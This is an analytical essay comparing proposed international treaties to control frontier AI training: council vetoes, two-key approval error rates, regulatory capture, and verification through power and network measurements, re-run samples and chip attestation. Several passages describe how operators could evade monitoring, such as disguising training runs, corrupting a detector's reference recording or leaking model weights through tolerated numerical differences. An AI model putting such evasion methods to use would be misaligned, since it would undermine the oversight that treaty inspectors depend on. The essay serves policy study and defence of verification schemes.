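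The Director-General's emergency power to change FLOP thresholds for thirty days also covers the size of cluster that states must declare and the boundaries of restricted research. Changes lapse after the thirty days unless the council approves them. If someone found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the Director-General could lower the limits the same day, but either power could block approval, and the old limits would return a month later. The article does not settle whether a council member could veto the change sooner, or whether the Director-General could reissue it after it lapsed.

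### From one agency to two powers

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the treaty published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. The agency would have the same three organs as the body that polices chemical weapons: a conference of all members, an executive council and a technical secretariat. Under Article III, each member has one vote in the conference, which elects ten of the council's fifteen members. Article IV gives the agency alone the decision on each training run.

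| | Web draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | United States and China, which may admit others |
| Council votes | Majority; two-thirds to appoint or recall the Director-General | Consensus |
| Veto for single states | None | Each council member, over any decision of the technical body |
| Approval of a run | The agency | American and Chinese inspectors; the technical body can also refuse |
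| No answer | Counts as approval after 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time | The run cannot start |
| Details of declared runs | Confidential unless the agency finds a violation | The technical body shares them with the United States and China |
| Exemptions | Two-thirds of the council | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes |
| Budget | All members pay | Council members pay |

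Neither the United States nor China could block much under the web draft. A quorum is ten of the fifteen council members, so six votes could be enough to change a training threshold. If all fifteen voted, the ten elected states could appoint a Director-General whom all five permanent members opposed.

Scher and colleagues' commentary gives reasons for the newer structure, though it does not discuss the switch directly. No agreement can work without the United States and China, and other strong states will join only if it suits their security and economic interests. The two powers do not trust each other, so each wants its own people to verify compliance, which is why the technical body gives both of them the details of declared runs. Scher and colleagues also want rule changes to require the agreement of as few states as possible.

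If every member has a veto, a larger council is more likely to deadlock. If each member independently blocked one proposal in ten, a council of two would approve 81% of proposals (0.9²), a council of five 59% and a council of fifteen 21%. The web draft avoids deadlock by having no vetoes, and the newer draft by having few members.

The new rule on silence is also more cautious. Under the web draft, an overworked agency could allow a run to go ahead by failing to answer in time, though the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked and governments could appeal against excessive delays. Under the newer draft, overworked inspectors delay runs instead. The change suits a treaty that treats uncertainty as a reason to refuse, but it removes the only protection that applicants had against delay.

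### How a second key changes the errors

Suppose each country's inspectors approve 10% of dangerous runs and refuse 10% of safe ones, and that the two countries' mistakes are independent. Requiring both countries to approve would let through 1% of dangerous runs (0.1 × 0.1) and refuse 19% of safe ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A single inspectorate would let through 10% of dangerous runs and refuse 10% of safe ones.

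Whether a second signature is worth requiring depends on how many runs are dangerous and how much harm they could do. Suppose ten of 1,000 applications are dangerous. On average, one inspectorate would approve one dangerous run and refuse 99 safe ones, while two inspectorates would approve 0.1 dangerous runs and refuse about 188 safe ones. The second signature therefore blocks about 99 more safe runs for each additional dangerous run it stops. That is a small loss if a dangerous run could end in human extinction, as Scher and colleagues fear, but a large one if the worst likely result is a faulty product that the developer can withdraw.

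The two sides' mistakes would probably be correlated. They would read the same file, apply the same list of techniques and perhaps run the same tests, so both might miss a few harmful documents hidden in an enormous dataset. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, both sides wrongly approve a dangerous run with probability 0.01 + 0.09ρ. At least one side wrongly refuses a safe run with probability 0.19 − 0.09ρ. At ρ = 1, the second inspectorate adds nothing. Each country could lower the correlation by developing its own tests and keeping them secret from the other.

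| Who decides | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| One inspectorate | 10% | 10% |
| Two, with independent errors | 1% | 19% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Two, with identical errors | 10% | 10% |
| Two, independent, one of which also blocks 30% of runs for political reasons | 0.7% | 43.3% |
| Majority of three, with independent errors | 2.8% | 2.8% |

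Political refusals block many safe runs and add little safety. In the table, one side blocks 30% of all runs at random, as a government might if it used permits as a bargaining chip. The share of dangerous runs that get through falls only from 1% to 0.7%, while the share of safe runs refused more than doubles. If the other side retaliated in kind, about 60% of safe runs would be refused.

Political approvals could be worse than political refusals. If the United States and China quietly agreed to sign each other's applications, the foreign signature would no longer be a check. Only the home country's inspectors would be left to review an application, and they have the most reason to approve it.

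The best argument for two keys is about cheating more than honest mistakes. A government that wanted a dangerous model would order its own inspectors to sign, so a purely national system would stop none of its runs. Foreign inspectors with the same 10% error rate would stop 90% of them. They would need to be independent of the home government, but not better at judging AI than its inspectors.

A panel of three that decided by majority would refuse far fewer safe runs than two keyholders would, but it would approve a somewhat larger number of dangerous ones. It would need a third inspectorate that both powers trusted. Each power would also have to accept being outvoted about what happened in its rival's data centres, which neither seems likely to do.

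These figures assume that a developer applies only once. If errors were independent, a developer who submitted the same dangerous run twenty times would have an 18% chance of getting both signatures at least once. Inspectors should therefore see every earlier refusal and the reasons for it, which Article IV does not require anyone to record.

### A network of safety institutes

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it, and choose how often to test a model during its development. The institutes or other public bodies would get access to the model's inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to pause the work. This is mainly a power to stop a run after training has begun.

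Scholefield and colleagues do not explain how the institutes would settle a disagreement. This matters because an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, where its staff have security clearance. The other institutes would have to accept its results, so in practice the American institute would judge American models. The British and American institutes have jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that close allies can share the work. Rivals would find this harder, and in early 2025 China had no official national institute, although five organisations together did similar work.

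The proposal is also unclear about what happens when the institutes cannot decide whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. One sentence requires them to be convinced that it does not, which suggests that a run should stop if they are unsure. The next requires a pause if they determine that it does, which suggests that the run should continue if they are unsure. Evaluations often give uncertain results, so the choice between these two wordings could decide many cases.

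Governments would make the final decision, because only they could enforce a pause. A state could ignore a finding by the institutes that it disliked, and the other members would then have to pressure it. The design has the advantage of building on existing organisations and working relationships. Governments could take the first step without admitting a rival's inspectors, though the full treaty also provides for inspections.

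### Certifying countries instead of runs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that national regulators license training runs above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as the companies that train such models and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify that a country's laws and regulators met them, but would not make individual licensing decisions. This approach comes from aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering regulation, where international bodies also check states' rules and supervision.

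Trade restrictions would enforce certification. Certified countries would refuse to import products that contained AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. To be certified, a country might have to write these bans into its own law. Enforcement usually fails because each government hopes that another will take on the burden of punishing an offender. If the bans were automatic, a government would have to act to avoid punishing one. But Trager and colleagues admit that if one or two large markets left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

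This design protects trade secrets better than the MIRI draft, because foreign officials would not normally need to see a company's code. It is also less precise, because a certificate covers a whole country. The organisation could respond to one reckless permit only with criticism or with a penalty that hit every AI company in that country. It would hesitate to use that penalty against the United States, because the other members want access to American customers and chips. The scheme also leaves out military and intelligence projects, where a secret race would be most likely.

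For smaller states, the organisation could inspect companies directly at the government's request. Trager and colleagues borrow an argument from Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its visits to a lift inspector's. People find an inspector's notice more reassuring than one saying that the owner of the house has checked the lift. The same argument applies against letting the United States and China rely on their own regulators.

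Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and data centres, first through documents and remote checks and perhaps later through visits. National regulators would still approve training runs. A Secure Chips Agreement, an equivalent of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the best chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's safeguards.

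The agreement would need few founding members, because the most important companies in making these chips are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Members could enforce it without a dramatic punishment, since a developer that stops getting new chips falls behind within a few years. But the states that control the supply would not be under the same pressure. If an American regulator approved a reckless training run, the other members could hardly withhold chips that an American company designs.

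Belfield thinks the agency would probably start with American allies and without China, because of hostility between the United States and China, China's anger at existing export controls and fears of espionage. This would make it much easier for the founding members to agree, but the agency would have no authority over China, the second leading AI power. Belfield relied on assessments from before September 2024 that chip smuggling was small and that China was years or decades away from having its own supply chain. The smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026 suggest that the assessment of smuggling was too optimistic.

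### One laboratory, or one owner of the chips

Some proposals would replace competing developers with a single one. The best known is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). In the version that Scholefield and colleagues attribute to Miotti and Wasil, only MAGIC could develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) calls such an organisation a "promising" idea, but its treaty text contains no exemption for one.

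Critics think that exempting MAGIC, the international laboratory, from the cap would defeat the cap's purpose. If nobody knows how to build AGI safely, MAGIC does not know either, and it could lose control of a model just as a company could. They also see a dilemma in where to set the cap. If it is so low that models just above it are surely harmless, countries will want to exceed it for their own projects. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure such models are harmless, MAGIC should not exceed it either.

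Supporters can answer that MAGIC would have no competitor, so it could spend a year investigating a strange result, while a company that paused to do so might lose its lead. Good security is also easier to arrange at one site than at ten. These advantages would reduce the pressure to take risks, but they would not solve the technical problem. Member governments that had paid for the laboratory might also push for results, and MAGIC would in effect be approving its own training runs unless an outside body had a veto.

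Whether the exemption defeats the cap's purpose therefore depends on what that purpose is. Exempting MAGIC would suit a cap meant to end the race between companies and states. If the cap is meant to prevent AGI until somebody can show that it is safe, the laboratory needs a limit too. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let its joint laboratory exceed 10²³ FLOP but would bar everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵. That is a twentieth of the computation behind Grok 4, so the laboratory's training runs would be smaller than those private companies already carry out.

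Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for an international laboratory. Scher and colleagues also allow none now, but their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a globally monitored development project and years of proven success in alignment research. Scher and colleagues therefore disagree with MAGIC's supporters partly about timing.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a less universal laboratory, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would invest in the project, receive a return, and ban all other frontier training runs in their territory. According to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a forum copy of the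 proposal, other governments and companies could buy shares and join, and the founders would encourage China to do so.

The same text concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends the choice as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares this with a project led by the United Nations, which would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China. But a UN project would be harder to set up, would have to make more concessions to authoritarian governments, and could get stuck in the Security Council. Forethought only tentatively prefers an international project, partly because such a project might concentrate power.

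Christoph (2024), in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, proposed a UN version. A general assembly would represent all members, an executive council would enforce policy, and separate boards would advise on science and protect fairness. The organisation would coordinate its own AGI programme, oversee the use of the results and enforce a moratorium on unauthorised AGI work, so it would be policing its own competitors. Christoph expects it to take five to seven years to become fully operational, which is slow when the leading models improve every few months.

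The choice of threshold also affects how much power such a body would have. One technical criterion in Christoph's definition of AGI development is a training run of more than 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP. A thousand H100s could perform that much computation in about a day, and GPT-3 exceeded it in 2020. If officials applied this criterion alone, the organisation would have a monopoly on a large part of ordinary AI development.

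A proposed International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would go further and hold most of the world's frontier computing power. At first it would make decisions through a streamlined procedure like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put six countries' coal and steel under a common authority in 1952. That authority decided by majority and could bind companies directly.

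An organisation that held the chips could easily refuse a run by not making them available, whereas the inspectors in the MIRI draft depend on the owner to obey or on somebody to notice that the chips are running. But the IOCCR's leaders would also decide who could use advanced AI and for what, which is far more power than refusing a permit. Its supporters want to keep such power out of unelected hands, so they would need strong limits on the organisation, as well as a way to stop a country from seizing the data centres on its territory.

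### Capture by companies

Regulators sometimes come to serve the industry they oversee, a problem known as capture. AI regulators would be vulnerable to this. Belfield expects international oversight to concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies, so the same officials would deal with the same few applicants year after year. The companies also have much of the expertise. According to Scholefield and colleagues, some developers argue that they can test their own models better than outsiders can, while researchers point out that a developer has little interest in finding faults in its product.

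Some designs would make industry capture easier. Trager and colleagues consider making their proposed organisation a public-private partnership, whose board could include companies, governments and trade unions. Forethought would let companies buy shares in the project it proposes. Belfield's proposed agency would both promote the benefits of frontier AI and check its safety, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. The US Atomic Energy Commission also had both roles, and Congress abolished it in 1974, partly because promoting nuclear power conflicted with regulating it.

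The two-key rule offers some protection against capture, because a company would have to win over inspectors from two hostile governments. But political lobbying could get around it. An American company has little hope of influencing Chinese inspectors, but it could persuade the White House to offer Beijing a concession in return for its signature. Under the MIRI draft, companies would also gain much more from a higher limit for everyone than from a single permit, so they would have most reason to lobby the council members and the Director-General. A treaty meant to prevent capture would have to cover those officials as well as the inspectors.

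### Two governments deciding for the rest

The MIRI draft gives the United States and China power over training in every other member state. A Japanese company or a Pakistani university would need approval from both Washington and Beijing. Either government could refuse alone, so the rivalry between them would not protect applicants. Both governments would also receive information about each training run, including runs by companies that compete with American or Chinese ones.

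Other states could attend some council discussions, but only by invitation and without a vote. The council would decide whether to admit new members, so either power could block them. A new member would gain a veto over the technical body but would have no inspectors at the training sites, because Article IV names only the two countries. States that refused to join would have no legitimate access to AI chips that could be used for dangerous development.

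Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as a reflection of existing power. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two therefore need each other's cooperation first, and then that of all other countries. Scher and colleagues expect other governments to join once they understand the danger, encouraged by security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions as a last resort.

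That explains why the two powers must agree, but not why each needs a veto over a small training run in Kenya. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but this is a weak precedent because the board has 35 members and no single state can veto its decisions. The board does reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI, so that the seats would change hands as countries' abilities changed.

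Belfield's agreement faces the same complaint about fairness. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty object that it divides the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not, and large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could say the same about AI. But a country could earn access under Belfield's plan by meeting published standards, whereas the MIRI draft would allow a state that met every standard to be refused without a reason.

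The draft could keep the requirement that both the United States and China approve training runs in either country, where the fear of cheating is greatest. For runs in other countries, the technical body could decide within a fixed time, and a refusal by either power could go to a wider panel for review. The two powers would lose little security, because they would still have inspectors at the site and could ask the technical body to order a pause. This would give smaller states a better reason to join than the threat of sanctions, though it would not make the treaty democratic.

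### Authoritarian misuse

A government could use the approval system against its own people. The MIRI draft provides for concentrating AI chips in a few places, monitoring training runs and keeping track of researchers. A government could refuse permits to a university that had criticised it, or use the search for hidden chips as a pretext for raiding an opposition newspaper.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence and managed to control it, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. When they announced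 the draft, they called their work ongoing and planned a further post on authoritarianism.

The comparison is persuasive for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but for others the treaty's surveillance is a certain drawback and rule by ten people only a distant possibility. The reply also barely covers China's role. China's authoritarian government would hold one of the two keys, receive details of training runs in democracies, and be able to block any reform of the council.

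International control would also protect people from some abuses better than others. Foreign inspectors might notice a government diverting chips to a secret project, but they would have no grounds to object if it refused permits to its critics, because the draft doesn't require governments to justify refusals. National courts could help in countries where they are independent. Elsewhere, requiring governments to publish each refusal and its reasons, except for security details, would at least let outsiders see a pattern.

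## Checking that chips are used only as approved

Once American and Chinese inspectors have both signed, a company can start its training run, but its engineers could then run code that the inspectors didn't approve, or use chips that normally serve an old chatbot to train a new model at night. Inspectors therefore need to find out what the declared chips are computing. The chips' owners will want inspectors to do this without learning trade secrets, customers' data or military plans.

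### What Article VII requires

Under Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, every member accepts continuous checks at its declared clusters. The treaty's technical body chooses and updates the methods. It can use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, security features in the chips, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It can also use declarations of each cluster's work, with inspectors re-running part of that work. To make permitted work easier to tell from training, it can limit the speed of the chips, the speed of the links between them, or the precision of their arithmetic.

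If these methods do not give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. The treaty could therefore take effect before the methods are ready, although some expensive hardware would sit idle until then.

The checks are mainly meant to detect training. Members may keep running existing models, and Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research on its successor.

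### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at RAND, divides the inspectors' task into four questions. Did the declared work happen as described? Did it comply with the rules? Did the known data centres do anything else? Are there undeclared data centres? The report proposes six "layers" of verification. Each layer could in principle answer all four questions, so the inspectors would not depend on any single layer.

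| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps signed records of its work | Most precise | Chips are insecure, and rivals may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data passing between chips | Owners can add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
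| External sensors | Meters estimate total work, and trusted computers re-run samples | Owners can add them to existing chips | Imprecise, and analysts lack some of the methods |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Nearly ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully |
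| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence themselves | Needs no cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). But some failures would probably occur together. For example, a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. If the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three that rely on people, the chance of missing the violation would be 25% (0.5²).

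The verification layers that rely on people work best when many people are involved. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them might have reported a violation. Baker and colleagues expect this protection could weaken as AI takes over engineering work, because a secret project would then need fewer people.

Baker and colleagues designed their layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Checking compliance with the MIRI draft would be harder, because it also covers much smaller clusters and shorter runs.

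### Inspectors and cameras

The inspectors and cameras that check the register can also guard against tampering, without any new technology. Inspectors seal the cabinets and trace the cables, and cameras show whether anyone has opened a server. Inspectors can also compare the building with its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites to rule out hidden rooms and pipes.

Scher and colleagues cite several precedents. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. American slaughterhouses may not operate unless government inspectors are present.

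These checks confirm that the declared chips are still there and that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment. They reveal almost nothing about what the chips are computing, since a server looks the same whether it is training a model or answering questions. A rival would learn the building's layout, equipment and security routines, but would not see any code or data. In nuclear arms control, the inspected state's staff accompany inspectors throughout, and they could do the same in a data centre.

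### Power, heat and network traffic

Inspectors can tell something about what a chip is doing from its power use. In inference the chip only makes predictions, but in training it must also work out how to change the model's weights and then update them. During each update the chip mostly waits for its memory, so its power use falls briefly. These repeated dips give training a distinctive rhythm in the supply current.

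Arms inspectors have used a similar method. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical. They did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads, without opening the missile.

Three experiments in 2026 tested whether measurements can reveal when AI chips are being used for training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They trained a program to recognise training runs, then over five rounds devised ways to disguise the runs and improved the detector. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*,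 clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of probe but trained the detector only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else.

| Test | Signal | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
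|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings, once a second, on nine models of chip | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, 10 million times a second, on one chip | 97% classified correctly | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current, about 200,000 times a second, on one chip | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes detected, with a median delay of 3 seconds |

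These results are encouraging, especially because disguising a training run also slows it, which gives inspectors more time to notice it. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a disguised run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long as an open one.

However, all three tests were much smaller than a treaty would require. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters and ran on a single chip. If every chip in a cluster of 10,000 produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour. The 8.8-hour figure is unreliable because it is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could investigate only when many chips raised alarms together, as the chips probably would in a large training run, but nobody has tested that rule.

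Kimpson's method also depends on the reference recording of permitted work. If inspectors leave out a permitted activity, the alarm sounds almost constantly, so they notice the mistake. If the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss training without any sign of failure. Running a known training job as a test exposes some of these failures but not all.

The built-in readings have a different weakness because they pass through software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will stop the operator from altering the readings. An inspector's own probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it. Baker and colleagues think precise estimates might require a sensor on every chip, meaning millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less exact.

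Slow readings of power and temperature contain no code or weights. Very fast measurements are riskier for the owner, because researchers have used similar signals to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector worked almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements per second. A treaty could limit how often the probes take measurements, which would probably leak less information and reduce accuracy only slightly.

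Heat measurements add little to power readings, but the two together are a good test of whether a cluster is switched off. If ten thousand idle H100s were put to work, the sudden demand for seven megawatts would be detectable.

Network measurements can be as simple as counting how much data enters and leaves. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world to calculate a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the originals and may later have to produce some of them for checking. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

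The device is still a design. A software simulation of it handled about 39 megabits a second, but a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but would not stop the work.

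### Slower links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by restricting the links between groups of chips. When several groups train one model together, each works on different data, and they must regularly combine their changes to the weights. Inference requires much less communication, since a group sends out little more than the text it generates.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. Suppose several such groups tried to train a model with 20 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each group would have to send about 40 gigabytes for each weight update. Sending that much takes 13 seconds over a link of 25 gigabits a second, the speed above which the MIRI draft counts chips as one cluster, and almost nine hours over a link of 10 megabits a second. A run on 400 billion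 tokens, with four million tokens per update, needs 100,000 updates, so the transfers alone would take about a century over the slower link.

The same slow link could carry the output of a busy chatbot. Cankaya and colleagues use a rate of 2,000 tokens a second per chip in their estimates. At that rate, with four bytes per token, the 128 chips would send about 8 megabits a second. Today's chat services wrap every token in about 200 bytes of formatting, which would raise the total to about 410 megabits a second, so the operator would have to add the formatting after the tokens cross the link.

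This method reveals almost nothing to a rival, because inspectors check the cables and switches and never see the code. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the site. It is probably the best early option for data centres that only run finished models.

Slow links between groups of chips cannot stop one group from training a model alone, however. At the speeds assumed for the register, a group of 128 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in less than a day and the forbidden 10²⁴ in about three months. A group of 16 would need two years to reach 10²⁴, but some large models may not run well on so few chips. Inspectors would have to combine slow links with power measurements or regular visits.

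Better methods for training across distant sites would also weaken the limit. If groups had to exchange only a hundredth as much data, the century in the example would shrink to a year. Scher and Thiergart list progress in such training among the main difficulties for verification, and the MIRI draft restricts research on it. Reinforcement learning is another problem, because the model spends much of its training generating text, which looks more like inference.

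### Re-running a sample of the work

The methods so far distinguish broad kinds of work. Inspectors can check that a particular training run followed its declaration by repeating parts of the run. The operator divides the run into segments and records the weights at the start of each, the data and code used, and the weights at the end. It gives the inspectors a hash of every record, so that it cannot alter the records later without being detected. The inspectors then pick segments at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats the calculations and compares the results with the records.

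If a share *p* of all segments is false and the inspectors check *k* segments, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 1% false segments and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of segments hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a million segments as for a hundred thousand. Smaller shares take more checks to detect. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of detecting false records that make up 0.1% of the total.

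Whether 1% is a small enough share depends on the size of the data centre. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours on H100s. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, 1% of a month's work is 72,000 chip-hours, about a quarter of such a run. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, it is 720,000 chip-hours, enough for two and a half runs. Inspectors would need to check about 770 segments of a month's records from the larger cluster to have a 95% chance of detecting one forbidden run.

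The calculation assumes that the records cover every chip. If the operator trained a secret model on chips that it recorded as idle or left out of the records, repeating the recorded work would not reveal it. Baker and colleagues would therefore compare the total confirmed work with what the chips could have done, as estimated from power measurements. To rule out one forbidden run, this comparison would have to account for more than 96% of a month's chip-hours for a cluster of 10,000 H100s, and 99.6% for a cluster of 100,000. External sensors may never be that precise, and Baker and colleagues consider them most suitable where a fairly large error is acceptable.

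The calculation also assumes that honest work gives the same result when repeated. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The chips in a large cluster do not always add them in the same order. If 1% of honest segments failed to match, 300 checks would produce three false accusations on average. Inspectors can allow small differences, but then they may miss small falsehoods. If they recognised a false segment only half the time, the chance of success with 300 checks would fall from 95% to 78%.

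Someone could also hide information in the small differences that are tolerated. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that always calculates in the same order would largely remove the problem. Cankaya and colleagues say the Chinese developer DeepSeek published such software in 2026 and reported little loss of speed.

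A prototype shows that keeping these records need not slow training very much. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that takes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, links the fingerprints in a signed chain and repeats randomly chosen updates. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it increased the largest model's training time by at most 19% and its memory use by at most 11%.

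Liu and Sharma want to help researchers trust one another's published results. The fast version of their method assumes that trainers cannot alter or imitate protected software on their own machines. That assumption may be reasonable for a university, but a treaty could not rely on it when the trainer is a government.

The re-runs need a place where neither side can cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster with two rings of security. The inspectors supply and guard the computers so that they can trust the results, and the operator controls what leaves the building so that its secrets stay inside. The cluster might output only a pass or a fail for each segment. Three hundred such answers contain at most 300 bits, compared with 320 billion in a 40-gigabyte model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, similarly proposes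 neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. Scher and Thiergart call infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

### Hardware attestation

Security features inside the chip could give inspectors the most precise evidence. Secure boot lets the chip start only with approved system software. That software records which model, code and data the chip uses, and the chip signs the record for inspectors to compare with the declaration. Confidential computing keeps information encrypted so that only a program both sides have agreed on can read it. Inspectors could then test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

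If attestation worked perfectly, it would prove exactly what ran on the chips while revealing only whether that use complied. It would also make constant visits unnecessary. Some designs would also let the treaty's council switch chips off remotely.

Chips are not currently secure enough for these checks. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 weaknesses in the relevant security features of Intel and AMD products in 2024 alone. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chinese inspectors would also have to trust reports from American-designed chips, and American inspectors would have to trust reports from Huawei's.

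A separate security processor beside each AI chip might avoid some of these problems. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory to be compared with the declared work. The processor could sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Engineers could add it to existing hardware, and both sides could examine a simple device more easily than a whole AI chip. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready to install in less than two years.

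### How soon the methods could be ready

The most widely used estimate of how long on-chip mechanisms would take to develop comes from a January 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They expected mechanisms that could withstand capable states to take two to five years, provided that those states feared serious consequences if caught. Less secure versions might take only months.

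In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still thought the best estimate was another two to five years, or late 2027 to late 2030. Adding the mechanisms to existing chips might take one or two years more, and waiting for new chips to replace the old ones might take about four.

The 2026 experiments do little to shorten this timetable because they mostly concern measurements taken outside the chip or records kept by software. Cankaya and colleagues cite an April 2026 survey's conclusion that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a very capable opponent. Funding has also been limited. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for one leading approach in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for such mechanisms in 2025.

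The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus among experts on whether hardware for checks between states is feasible. The most optimistic thought it would need two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic considered it totally impossible. The board therefore suggests starting with simpler steps, such as reports by developers and records that are hard to falsify. Before renting out large amounts of computing power, cloud companies could also check that the customer has notified the authorities.

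Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, because they found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But they expect that states could defeat the technical layers until researchers have built the devices and let skilled attackers test them. Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of research, and add that governments can often make up for missing technology by allowing more physical access. The second claim seems right for counting chips or checking cables, but it is less convincing for software, because an inspector standing next to a server cannot see what it is calculating.

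### Military sites and the power switch

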